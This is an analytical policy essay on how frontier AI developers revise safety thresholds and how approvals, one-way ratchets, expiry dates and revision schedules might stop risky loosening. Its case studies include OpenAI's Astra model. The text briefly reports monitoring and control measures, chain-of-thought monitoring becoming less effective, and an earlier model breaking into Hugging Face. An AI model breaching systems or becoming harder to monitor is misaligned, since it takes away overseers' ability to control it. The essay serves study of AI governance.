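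State law could limit the damage from a federal mistake. None of the three bills in Congress would override stronger state laws, so a state could keep a stricter threshold after the federal government loosened its own. Anthropic's draft would have overridden some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Stanciuc reports that after the leak, the company told lawmakers this wording was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

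A regulator also needs enough skilled people. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a proposal for federal checks before release, warns that the checks would be only as effective as CAISI's staff and tools allow, since the agency would have to keep up with every frontier release. But there are only about five frontier labs, so the institute thinks government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a new private industry of assessors. Reviewing threshold revisions would take staff too. A dedicated team could probably review all the weakenings that Zhu counted, but a few officials who also have to test every model could not.

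In the short run, regulators can't fill the gap. None of the bills has become law. If the SAFE AI Act passed, most of its measures would start only 18 months later, although the emergency power to halt a model would come almost immediately. Until such measures take effect, whoever approves loosenings will mostly have to work within the companies' own rules.

### What happens when the approver says no

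The effect of an approval rule depends on who has to act when the evidence is unclear. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The risk would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control, and involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. If the evidence were inconclusive, the government would probably lose and the model would go ahead. Under a licensing system like MONITOR's, the same evidence could be a reason to withhold approval.

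The company should have to justify any revision to a threshold for severe, irreversible harm, because it wants the change and holds most of the evidence. At Anthropic, the trust would need the right to refuse a loosening, just as it can already refuse Risk Reports based on rivals' risk. It would also need the right to have an outside reviewer examine the proposed text. OpenAI could require its Safety and Security Committee to approve a loosening before it takes effect, instead of relying on the board to reverse it later. Both companies could make these changes using existing bodies, without waiting for Congress. A less demanding version would leave the decision with management or the board but require them to publish any objection from the trust or committee, along with a reply.

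An approver can also fail by never deciding. A deadline would help, but the rule has to specify what happens when it passes. If silence counts as consent, a busy trust may let a serious loosening through unread, but if it counts as refusal, a repair could wait indefinitely. The rule could instead keep the old text in force and send the proposal to a substitute reviewer whom the trust or the regulator had chosen in advance. Approvers should give written reasons for refusing, so a company can correct a misunderstanding and try again.

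Approvers should also be able to refuse part of a revision. A board that can only accept or reject a complete rewrite, such as Anthropic's Version 3.0, may accept a bad loosening to get the fixes. If it could strike out individual changes, the company would have to justify the important ones separately. Some changes depend on each other, so the company would need a chance to redraft before the rest took effect.

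## Can a threshold be allowed to move only one way?

An approval procedure always leaves somebody with the power to approve loosening a standard. Under a strict ratchet rule, the standard may only be made stricter, and no board, trust or regulator can agree to loosen it. A ratchet with exceptions permits loosening only on grounds listed in advance, such as a proven mistake.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI applies a ratchet, a rule that allows only tightening, to its capability thresholds. Their critics have mostly asked for something milder, such as a comment period or a list of every material change. The July text of the FRONTIER Act has a one-way rule for the size of the models and developers it covers, but that rule allows only loosening. But some AI rules contain part of a ratchet, and two American environmental laws have had complete ones since 1987.

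### Partial ratchets in AI rules

The closest thing to a one-way rule in Anthropic's policy applies to safeguards, and the thresholds can still move in either direction. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on" its ASL-3 protections. It may change the details if the measures remain at least as robust. The classifiers that screen for dangerous requests and answers have a fixed baseline. They must be at least as robust as the first set Anthropic deployed, so a tester could compare the two by running the same attacks against both.

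The promise is weaker than it looks. It appears in a table column that Anthropic describes as an overview of commitments made elsewhere, not a source of separate plans. The general rule for safeguards described in a Risk Report lets the company either keep to the description or report noteworthy changes. Anthropic adds only that it should make "a strong attempt" to stop lasting changes from significantly raising the risk. The floor was also set after the company excluded more insiders from the ASL-3 security standard in May 2025, so it preserves that loosening. The board can delete the promise in the same way as any other part of the policy.

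Anthropic's rule for its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published set of goals for security, alignment and other safety work, restricts the reasons for loosening a goal rather than the direction of change. The goals are not hard commitments, but Anthropic will "strive to avoid" making them less ambitious simply because it cannot achieve them. It keeps past Roadmaps online and has to discuss changes and missed goals in its Risk Reports. Outsiders will find the rule hard to check, because a company that misses a goal has usually also learned something about the goal and can give that as its reason for changing it.

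European law goes further. The EU treats certain uses of AI, including some in recruitment, as high-risk and attaches extra duties to them. The EU AI Act's *Article 7* lets the European Commission change the list, with a different test for each direction:

- To add a use, the Commission must find that it falls within one of the areas already covered and is at least as risky as the uses already listed.
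- To remove a use, the Commission must find that it no longer poses any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection under EU law.

A use of moderate risk can therefore be too safe to add to the list, yet too risky to remove if it is already there. This makes the list hard to change in both directions, so it is not quite a ratchet. The second condition for removal is closer to one because it forbids any net loss of protection, although another law could make up for protection lost under the Act. Additions and removals follow the same legal procedure, so the asymmetry is entirely in what the Commission must find. The Commission has considerable discretion in making those findings, since the eleven criteria for judging risk include the size of the benefits.

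These conditions bind the Commission but not the EU's legislators, who in 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. That year they also added a similar condition elsewhere in the EU AI Act, which lets the Commission limit duties that overlap with other product-safety laws only if the overall level of protection does not fall.

The EU's closest equivalent to a capability threshold is legally no harder to raise than to lower. *Article 51* of the AI Act, as the European Commission publishes it, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission must amend that figure when necessary to reflect "the state of the art", and the article sets no extra condition for raising it.

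### Marginal-risk clauses

A marginal-risk clause is the opposite of a ratchet, because it states in advance a condition under which a developer may weaken its safeguards. OpenAI added one in 2025. Anthropic had one in a footnote to its October 2024 policy, and now has rules for any Risk Report that relies on a comparison with competitors.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, October 2024 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
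|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent protection, and poses a serious risk to the world | Anthropic judges that industry-wide risk is high and relies partly on marginal risk to go ahead |
| Limit on total risk | No meaningful increase | None stated | None stated, but the benefits must justify the risks |
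| Must the company stay safer than the rival? | Yes, and share information to support the claim | No | No |
| What it must disclose | The adjustment | The overall level of danger | How rivals compare, how much this affected the decision, the benefits of going ahead, and its efforts to get regulation |

OpenAI's conditions are the most demanding on paper, but their trigger is broader than its announcement suggested. The announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only a rival that "releases" a high-risk system, whereas the framework also covers one that develops such a system without releasing it. OpenAI has to confirm the facts rigorously in either case, but outsiders can do little to check a claim about a rival's unreleased model.

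The requirement to stay safer than the rival also makes the minimum level of safeguards depend on the least careful company. Suppose developers score their safeguards out of 10. A developer at 9 could drop to 5 if a rival released a dangerous model with safeguards at 4. Every other developer with the same clause could do the same, and if a newcomer then appeared at 2, they could all drop to 3. The limit on total risk ought to prevent this, but each developer judges only the risk it adds itself. If five developers each add 2% to the total and each considers 2% too little to matter, the total rises by about 10%. OpenAI's clause also has no provision for restoring the old safeguards if the rival later improves.

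OpenAI has a second route with fewer conditions. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards for an ordinary release are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the baseline risk from rivals' models that have crossed the same thresholds. A reckless rival could therefore lead the group to accept weaker safeguards without anyone invoking the marginal-risk clause. OpenAI would not then have to announce an adjustment or show that it was still safer than the rival.

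A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, nevertheless calls the clause good, because a company that has already described when it might relax its safeguards has less to lose by admitting that they are inadequate, and because a public promise to share evidence is better than nothing. But the post expresses no trust that OpenAI would meet the condition of staying more protective than its rival, and judges the framework too weak to constrain the company anyway.

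An escape clause gives fair warning only if people know about it. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commenter responds to earlier suggested wording under which a company "may cease adhering" to its commitments if a rival that ignores them is close to building more capable models. The commenter complains that Anthropic employees, in conversations over several years, never described the policy as conditional on what other companies did, though the commenter does not object to the framing itself.

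A marginal-risk clause, which lets a company weaken its safeguards in response to a rival's conduct, can either allow loosening or restrain it, depending on what the company could do without the clause. If the company were otherwise under a strict ratchet, which permits only tightening, the clause would allow loosening. OpenAI and Anthropic can already rewrite their frameworks, so conditions on one kind of loosening might restrain them slightly. But a developer that finds the conditions inconvenient can revise the framework instead or, in OpenAI's case, count the rival's model as part of the baseline. The conditions would bind only if the clause were the only way a rival's conduct could justify weaker safeguards.

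A competitor's conduct can also be a reason to tighten. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it promises to match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay its own models until it can. This promise does not apply if even one of those competitors cannot make that case. If a single competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make "a significant effort" to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

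### The air-conditioner standard

US efficiency standards for household appliances are close to a strict ratchet. Since 1987 the Energy Department has had to review them periodically, and it may not adopt a new standard that "decreases the minimum required energy efficiency" of a covered product. *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Abraham*, a 2004 judgment of the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit, describes what happened when the department tried to adopt a weaker standard.

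The standard set a minimum seasonal energy efficiency ratio (SEER), which measures how much cooling an air conditioner delivers over a season for each unit of electricity. Congress had set the minimum at 10 for the most common type. On 22 January 2001, seven years after its deadline, the department published a rule raising it to 13 and gave manufacturers until January 2006 to comply. A new president had taken office two days earlier. On 2 February the department postponed the rule's formal effective date without asking for public comment, and in April it suspended the rule indefinitely. In May 2002 it withdrew SEER 13 and adopted SEER 12.

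SEER 12 was 20% stricter than the standard manufacturers were then meeting, but it was looser than SEER 13, since an air conditioner that only just met it would use about 8% more electricity for the same cooling than one that only just met SEER 13. So that the change would count as a tightening, the department wrote its own definition of when the ratchet began to apply. Under that definition, a published standard would be protected only after its effective date had passed and the department had finished any reconsideration.

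Environmental and consumer groups and ten states challenged the change, and the Second Circuit ruled for them, striking down SEER 12. It held that the ratchet protected a standard from the day the department published it, even though manufacturers had five years to comply. Under the department's definition, officials could have published strict standards to meet their deadlines and then suspended them forever, which would have given them control over a provision that Congress wrote to limit their discretion. The court also found the first postponement invalid because the department had not sought public comment. The department had claimed urgency, but the only approaching deadline was one it had set itself.

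Manufacturers who thought SEER 13 too strict had 60 days to ask a court of appeals to review the original rule, and their trade association had done so. A court could therefore still find that the department had been wrong to adopt the standard, even though the ratchet barred the department from loosening it.

The law has no exception for new evidence, however. In 2021, the department reassessed the strictest option it had considered for industrial pumps and cut its estimate of the energy saved by about a third, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reforming the Energy Policy and Conservation Act* (2026). The department can respond to such a finding by leaving a standard unchanged, but not by lowering it.

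Officials are still trying to get around the rule. In May 2025 the department announced 24 actions to cut back energy and water standards. It argued, among other things, that the ratchet protects only the levels Congress itself wrote into the statute. Under that reading, the minimum efficiency for air conditioners would again be SEER 10. Legal Planet's *No, DOE, You Can’t Roll Back Product Efficiency Standards* (2025), a post on an environmental-law blog, argues that the most natural reading protects whatever requirement is now in force. The department also argued that the ratchet does not cover products the statute never named. Two of the 24 actions were final rules, and by August 2026 both had taken effect and ended regulation of the products they covered.

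Congress can override a rule that standards may only be tightened. It revoked three newly tightened standards in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. In February 2026 the House passed a bill that would let the department revoke a standard if someone petitioned for the change and the standard failed a four-part test.

### The exceptions for water permits

Permits under the Clean Water Act limit what a factory or sewage works may discharge. Section 402(o) of the Act (U.S. Code, *Title 33—Navigation and Navigable Waters*) generally forbids regulators to renew or modify a permit with looser limits. It covers limits that a permit writer set case by case, which regulators cannot loosen to match later national guidelines, and limits set to protect the quality of a particular river or lake. The table gives the exceptions, each with an invented counterpart for AI.

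| A limit may loosen if | Possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|
| The facility has undergone material and substantial changes that justify it | The developer now offers the model only to vetted users |
| New information would have justified a looser limit when the regulator issued the permit | A trial shows that a model's advice helps would-be attackers less than the developer assumed |
| The regulator finds that a case-by-case permit rested on a technical mistake or a misreading of the law | A threshold's wording catches models it was never meant to catch |
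| Events outside the permit holder's control make it necessary, with no reasonable remedy | A rival releases a similar model without safeguards |
| The permit holder has received one of several modifications named elsewhere in the Act | A regulator grants a waiver under a procedure laid down in law |
| The holder installed the required treatment equipment and ran it properly, but still could not meet the limit | The developer built the required safeguard and it fell short |

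Even when an exception applies, a revised limit may not be looser than the national guidelines in force at the time, and it may not cause a breach of the quality standard for the water that receives the discharge. According to guidance from the EPA, the federal environmental regulator, the exceptions Congress wrote resemble ones already in the agency's regulations. Regulators use them. In *Rio Hondo Land v. EPA*, a court upheld a permit that raised the limit on nitrogen from a treatment plant, and found that the agency had properly applied an exception.

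The exception for new information applies only if the information would have justified a looser limit at the start, which rules out most changes of circumstance. A rival's later release would not qualify, because it has no bearing on whether the original threshold was right. The U.S. Code also excludes "revised regulations, guidance, or test methods". Without that exclusion, officials could loosen a limit by changing how they measured pollution, even if the water had not changed.

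An AI rule could not copy the exclusion exactly. Most of what developers learn about dangerous capabilities comes from new tests, and Anthropic has found that its most accurate tests change often. Excluding all revised tests would therefore discard most of the evidence, but accepting them all would let a developer escape the threshold by writing a new test. A compromise would be to accept a new test only if the developer also reported the same model's score on the old one and an outside evaluator had repeated the work. Readers could then tell how much of a change in results came from the new test rather than from the model.

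The exception for a plant that cannot meet its limit allows a goal to be lowered because it proved unachievable, which Anthropic's Roadmap discourages. But the permit holder must first build and run the equipment, and the limit is then loosened only to the level the plant achieved. These requirements address the suspicion that a company gave up early. Under such a rule, a developer could not loosen a security standard for being too difficult until it had installed the controls and shown where they failed.

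The floor for water quality works in the opposite direction from a marginal-risk clause. It applies to the whole river, so the more pollution other plants add, the less room any one plant has to loosen its own limit. Under a marginal-risk clause, a developer can treat danger from other companies as a reason to accept more risk from its own models. The two differ partly because a water regulator can also act against the other plants, whereas an AI developer has no authority over its rivals. A marginal-risk clause is therefore easier to defend while nobody regulates the whole industry, and would lose most of its justification if a regulator did.

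### Would a ratchet hold for AI thresholds?

The appliance ratchet worked in 2004 partly because 12 is clearly less than 13. A few AI commitments are almost as clear. One of the two ways to reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is to produce a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. Changing the fifth to a tenth would plainly loosen the threshold. The other way is to build a "superhuman research-scientist agent", and if OpenAI redefined that term, a court would have little basis for deciding whether the new definition was looser.

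A vaguely worded threshold can move even if its text never changes. OpenAI's High threshold in biology and chemistry concerns meaningful help to novices, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that this could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. A rule against loosening the text would not stop the company from shifting between the two. Anthropic's recommendations for the industry are even harder to protect. Anthropic found fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid, and now asks for a strong argument that the risk is contained. Zvi objects that the company itself decides "what is a good argument", so its standard could weaken without any edit.

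Enforcement is a larger gap. The Energy Department could not repeal its ratchet, because only Congress could change the statute. Opponents of SEER 12 had the right to sue, and the court could restore the stricter rule. A ratchet in a company's framework has none of these protections if the board it binds can also delete it. The board would then control the limit on its own discretion, which the Second Circuit refused to let the department do.

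A ratchet can bind a board only if it is in a document that the board cannot change alone, such as a statute, a licence or a rule that needs the trust's consent to amend. California law requires a developer to follow its published framework, so a ratchet that also forbade its own removal might have some legal force there. Nobody has tested this, and a court could well decide that the developer was free to delete the clause, because the same law lets developers modify their frameworks if they publish a justification.

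Exceptions are the easiest part to write, but someone has to decide when they apply. For water permits, the regulator, not the polluter, determines whether there was a technical mistake. Anthropic's past loosenings suggest that much would depend on that decision. The July 2026 change to its threshold for automated research could count as correcting a mistake. Anthropic meant the threshold to detect the onset of dramatic self-improvement, but a model could meet the earlier wording while overall progress stayed constant. The move from testing every three months to every six could count as a response to new information, because it rested on experience the company did not have when it set the interval. The May 2025 exclusion of more insiders would probably not qualify. Anthropic judged the threats differently but cited no new evidence, which is closer to revised guidance than to new information.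 If its judgement was right, the ratchet would have preserved an unnecessary safeguard.

A strict rule that commitments can be tightened but never loosened is plausible at present only for a few commitments that outsiders can measure, such as the robustness of classifiers against a fixed set of attacks or the longest permitted gap between risk reports. Capability thresholds would need exceptions and an outside body to apply them. Developers would also have a reason to set weak thresholds at the start, because they could not loosen them later.

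The air-conditioner case suggests that if a threshold gets a ratchet, the protection should begin on the day the threshold is published. If it began only when a model reached the threshold, a developer could loosen the text the week before, when the pressure to do so is greatest. The protection would also have to cover suspensions and postponements, as well as changes of wording.

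## Would expiry dates and revision schedules fixed in advance work better?

A ratchet limits the direction in which a threshold can move. A developer can instead accept that the threshold will change but limit when it can change. A sunset clause does this by giving the threshold an expiry date. A revision schedule keeps the threshold in force and fixes in advance when the developer will reconsider it.

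### What happens when nobody acts

If the board does nothing, an expiry date on a threshold loosens it, while an expiry date on a loosening restores the stricter rule. The table shows how each kind of clause would affect a hypothetical developer over twelve months.

| Date | The threshold expires | The loosening expires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January | The board adopts a threshold that calls for strong protection of model weights. It runs until 31 December. | The board relaxes an existing rule on protecting model weights. The relaxation runs until 31 December. |
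| June | A new model reaches the threshold, and the developer protects its weights as required. | The developer releases a new model under the relaxed rule. |
| October | Staff ask the board to renew the threshold. | Staff ask the board to renew the relaxation. |
| December | The directors disagree about the wording and put off the vote. | The directors disagree about the wording and put off the vote. |
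| 1 January | The developer may drop the protection. | The developer must meet the old rule or withdraw the model. |

The directors act the same way in both columns and never decide that the weaker rule is safe. But by the end of the year, the first developer is free to use weaker protection, while the second has to return to stronger protection.

In the earlier illustration, a wrongly loose rule does 10 units of harm a year and a needlessly strict one does 1. Suppose a board has 100 thresholds and 100 relaxations with sunset clauses, lets 20 of each lapse because it runs out of time, and should have renewed half of those. In the following year, losing the ten thresholds does 100 units of harm and losing the ten relaxations does 10. If needless strictness is the worse mistake, doing 3 units of harm a year while wrongful looseness does 1, the totals are 10 for the thresholds and 30 for the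 relaxations. A sunset clause should therefore apply to whichever rule would do less harm by lapsing, which is usually the relaxation when the risks are severe and irreversible.

Anthropic called its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 "precautionary and provisional" and could drop them only if it established that the model did not need them, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published on the day of the model's release. A six-month expiry date would have ended the protections in November 2025, while the evidence was still unclear, unless the company had renewed them.

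Legislatures have used sunset clauses for decades, and the US Congress has both renewed expiring laws and let them lapse. In 2001 it passed the Patriot Act, which gave the government new surveillance powers after the September 11 attacks, and set sixteen of the act's provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent and gave the other two a new expiry date, which it extended repeatedly before those provisions lapsed in March 2020. In 1994 Congress banned certain semi-automatic weapons for ten years, and it let the ban expire in September 2004.

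The two cases suggest that it matters who wants the renewal, though two famous cases cannot show how often legislatures renew expiring provisions. The agencies that used the surveillance powers had good reason to ask for them again and could point to investigations that relied on them. A developer with a loosened safeguard would be in a similar position. By December it would have customers using the model, and letting the loosening lapse could mean taking a product off the market. The expiry date would then lead to a yearly vote that nearly always renewed the loosening.

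An expiry date can also make a bad loosening easier to pass. A director who would refuse to relax a security rule permanently may agree to relax it for a year, and then renew it for another. After five renewals, the rule has been loose for six years, although nobody approved more than one year at a time.

A stricter form of the clause would reduce both problems. It could require the developer to show in September, three months before the relaxation ends, that it can meet the old rule on time. That would prevent the developer from arguing in December that returning to the old rule is impossible. The clause could also require an outside body's consent for a second renewal. Each renewal request could have to report what the developer had learned since the last one, because a developer that had learned nothing in a year would have a weak case for another year.

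### A duty to review is not a schedule

Developers already have to review their frameworks regularly. California's SB 53 requires them to do this every year and make updates where appropriate, and Microsoft promises to discuss its framework yearly.

These duties set a minimum number of reviews but don't limit changes between them. Anthropic issued seven new versions of its policy between October 2024 and July 2026, when a yearly duty would have required one or two reviews. A company under such a duty can still change a threshold in the week before a launch. It can also complete its yearly review by reading the document and changing nothing, because the duty doesn't specify what evidence would call for a change.

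A date in a law may also do little if nothing happens once the date passes. The US Energy Department missed its air-conditioner deadline by seven years, and the weaker standard stayed in force during that time. Legislators can move dates too, as the EU's did for high-risk AI systems.

A useful schedule therefore has to set a date, identify the evidence, state which results would lead to which decision, and keep the existing text in force if nobody decides. It also has to prevent a developer from loosening a threshold for a model the developer is already assessing. The table below illustrates such a schedule for a threshold on cyberattacks. No developer has adopted this schedule.

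| Item | Specimen schedule (illustration only) |
|---|---|
| Threshold | The model can break into well-defended systems without human help, using flaws that nobody knew about. |
| Decision dates | 1 March and 1 September 2027 |
| Evidence closes | 30 days before each decision. The developer publishes the evidence and any proposed wording that day. |
| Evidence | Scores on tests chosen at the previous review; an outside team's trial against defended systems; a record of real incidents |
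| Ground for tightening | A model below the threshold did serious damage in the trial or in the real world. |
| Ground for loosening | Models at the threshold failed to break into the outside team's systems at two reviews in a row. |
| Any other result, or no decision | The threshold stays as it is. |
| Models under assessment | A looser text does not apply to a model that had finished its main training run, or had reached a warning score, when the evidence closed. |
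| Between decision dates | The developer may tighten the threshold at any time. It may loosen it only through the emergency procedure. |
| Changes to the schedule | Postponing a review or dropping a kind of evidence takes effect only after the next decision date. |

Suppose the evidence for the March decision closes on 30 January 2027. A model finishes its main training run on 10 January and reaches a warning score on 20 February. If the board loosens the threshold on 1 March, the old text still governs this model because its training finished before the evidence closed. A rule based only on the date of the warning score would let the model through under the new text, and a developer could arrange that by running its tests three weeks late.

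A ban on loosening thresholds during an assessment has to apply to the model being assessed, rather than to the framework's text. If it froze the text during every assessment, some developers could hardly ever change a threshold. OpenAI took 27 days to go from its first doubts about its Astra model to a published report on it. A developer that ran four assessments of that length a year, with a sixty-day pause after each, would be unable to change its framework for 348 days out of 365.

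Schedules delay honest corrections. Under the specimen, evidence that arrived at a random moment would wait an average of three months for the next closing date and another month for the decision. If a needlessly strict threshold causes a loss of 1 unit a year, that four-month delay causes a loss of about 0.33. In the earlier illustration, stopping a mistaken loosening avoided a loss of 1.75 units, so the schedule would be worth having if it stopped one mistake for every five justified loosenings it delayed. Thirty days' notice alone needed to stop only one for every 21. To justify the extra delay, the schedule has to separate the timing of revisions from the timing of launches, which notice cannot do.

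Naming the evidence in advance is difficult because the best tests change often, as Anthropic found. The specimen therefore sets tests only one review ahead, so a test is never more than about six months old when the board relies on it. It also keeps the outside trial as a check that does not depend on a particular test. If a better test appears in May, the developer can use it at once to tighten the threshold, or enter it for the following review if it supports loosening the threshold.

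A developer could still delete the schedule and loosen its threshold at any time. But outsiders would then know that it had departed from its own schedule, without having to guess at its motives or compare two long documents.

### The promise to define ASL-4

Anthropic's first policy contained something close to a revision schedule. In September 2023 the company described the safety levels for its current models and the next tier of risk, but left the level above, ASL-4, for later. As quoted by Obsolete, Anthropic would "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". The deadline was tied to an event instead of a date, which made sense when nobody knew how fast models would improve. The purpose was to define each level before any model came near it.

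In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Obsolete reported that Anthropic's policy at the time did not publicly define ASL-4, and that the company might have abandoned one of its earliest promises. Anthropic nevertheless said in its announcement that it had ruled out the need for the ASL-4 standard.

Anthropic disputed the charge. A spokesperson called the 2023 text "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had redefined the levels as sets of increasingly strict safeguards and no longer required the company to define the next set in advance. After publication, Anthropic added that its current policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4.

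The second reply answers part of the criticism. Anthropic had kept its promise to define a threshold, which a company needs in order to rule out that a model requires ASL-4 protections. But the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", the tests that would show a model approaching the threshold, and Obsolete found that the current policy did not include them in the promised detail.

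The date of the change is less clear than either side suggested. The October 2024 revision reorganised the levels, but Anthropic's changelog records the end of the commitment under 31 March 2025, 52 days before the release. A reader commented under the article that Anthropic had replaced the promise with another one, to reconsider its thresholds once a model reached a new level. The 2023 promise required the company to do the work before the model arrived, but under the replacement the work starts when the model arrives, which is when the pressure to choose a convenient threshold is greatest.

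The two sides also disagreed about how openly Anthropic had made the change. The main version history on its website did not flag it, but a redline linked from the same page discussed it, and Obsolete corrected its article to say so. The reader thought the correction was still too grudging, because the changelog at the end of one version and the version history in the next both recorded the change. Anthropic had disclosed the change, but in places that a reporter looking for it missed at first.

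The spokesperson rejected the suggestion that the company could update its commitments at any time, citing its defined process of board approval and consultation with the trust. That process specifies who decides on changes but sets no schedule, so the company can start it at any time.

A schedule would have changed this case in two ways. The policy could have made the definition due when a model reached ASL-3 or on 1 January 2025, whichever came first. Anthropic would then have met the deadline or openly missed it almost five months before the release. The policy could also have specified what would happen if the definition was late, for instance that the company would not release an ASL-3 model until it had published the missing tests. The 2023 commitment included no such consequence, so once it became inconvenient, it was easier for the company to remove than to fulfil.

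Removing it may still have been right, because warning tests written in 2023 for the models of 2026 would probably have been poor. Anthropic's later experience with tests suggests this too. The sensible revision would have been to promise the tests by a date closer to the models they were meant for, but Anthropic dropped the deadline as well as the detail.

### The Astra case

A model crosses OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them. The second is that it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a broad goal. When OpenAI disclosed its first doubts about Astra on 7 August 2026, the highest level its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached was High,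 one level below Critical.

On 18 August OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which linked its new caution to Astra and the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework because, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), most of the document dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems the company was building.

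OpenAI did not loosen the threshold in the months after this announcement, though the timing, eleven days after a model appeared to have reached the threshold, is what critics of self-written rules would expect before a loosening. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that the model met the Critical threshold under the existing framework, the first of its models to do so. The company's plain-language description, that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, closely follows the first of the two routes. OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised framework by early December, more than fifteen weeks after it announced the rewrite.

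OpenAI tightened its safeguards over the same period. In August it isolated its test environments, strengthened the protection of model weights and paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new security requirements. It also began to monitor every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. Constantin reports that the new monitoring samples every token, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. It is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes and adds about 20% to the computing cost. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated what that model could do. The company also paused about two weeks of training and put its largest run on hold.

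In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for three stages: research, internal use and public release. According to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, OpenAI trains its models without an internet connection, stops the work automatically if a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet, and can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

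Some of OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, has a long chapter on how well this monitoring works. According to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), the card records that it works substantially less well than it did for earlier models. So while OpenAI was monitoring more of the model's activity, one important source of evidence became less informative. InfoQ also reports that in expert-led cybersecurity tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system and built working attacks on them.

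The safeguards are harder to judge against the framework, because the 2025 text set no standard for safeguards during the development of a Critical model. OpenAI worked out that standard in August, when it had already built Astra, and described the safeguards for critical capabilities in the same announcement that classified the model. They were stricter than its earlier practice, but it is impossible to tell whether they were as strict as OpenAI would have required before it built the model, because there is no earlier standard to compare them with.

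A schedule could have closed this gap without anyone having to predict when a Critical model would arrive. OpenAI had classed GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, six months before its first doubts about Astra. If the framework had required OpenAI to publish the safeguards for a Critical model in cybersecurity within ninety days of its first High one, they would have been due in May, and outsiders could have compared them with what OpenAI did in August. OpenAI had said it expected to update the framework in time, but that statement set no such deadline.

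The rewrite is not yet settled, so loosening is still a concern. A new version may raise the Critical threshold now that a model has crossed it, or require less of models that cross it. Under the specimen schedule, OpenAI could make such a change for future models if it published supporting evidence, but Astra would stay under the version in force when it first crossed the threshold.

### Shared limits that rise as safety improves

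On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed a version of this idea for the whole industry in *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. It argues for limits "on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", where superintelligence means AI well beyond human ability. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, quotes the two principles, that there should be "evolving limits" on how smart such systems become relative to people and that passing each threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place".

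*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) describes two reasons the limits could loosen: growing confidence in methods for safety, security and alignment, and growth in human abilities. A developer that failed to show enough would have to stay within the existing limits, so the stricter limits would remain if nobody acted. Unlike a marginal-risk clause, the proposal would not let anyone go further because a rival was careless, and it would give a company that wanted to go further a reason to invest in safety research.

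The second reason for loosening thresholds is more doubtful. If people count as more capable because they work with AI tools, then each generation of AI would raise the limit on the next, even if no one had become better at controlling AI.

OpenAI wants to measure progress mainly by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n pieces of text that actually came next, then

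- perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gave three successive pieces probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 would have a perplexity of 4, meaning its average uncertainty equals that of a choice between four equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on intelligence would set a minimum perplexity for all models.

A numerical limit like this would make loosening easy to see, since moving it from 4 to 3.5 would plainly loosen it. But according to Faisal, Jakub Pachocki, the OpenAI chief scientist who proposed the measure, acknowledges that it is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from chain-of-thought reasoning. A developer could therefore make a model much more capable by letting it reason for longer, without its score crossing the limit. Nobody outside OpenAI can check its published scores either, because they come from internal code.

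The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what a model does. That is a demanding test for OpenAI to choose, given the recorded decline in how easily Astra can be monitored. Astra would presumably have failed a rule requiring each model to be at least as easy to monitor as the one before.

OpenAI's November proposal leaves out most of the procedure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the company does not propose a first limit, a body to check compliance or a consequence for breaking the rules. Faisal adds that it gives no timetable. Downes concludes that the proposal is a fancy way of having no limits at all. It also gives governments no role, although ten weeks earlier, in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, OpenAI had called for national and international standards with American leadership.

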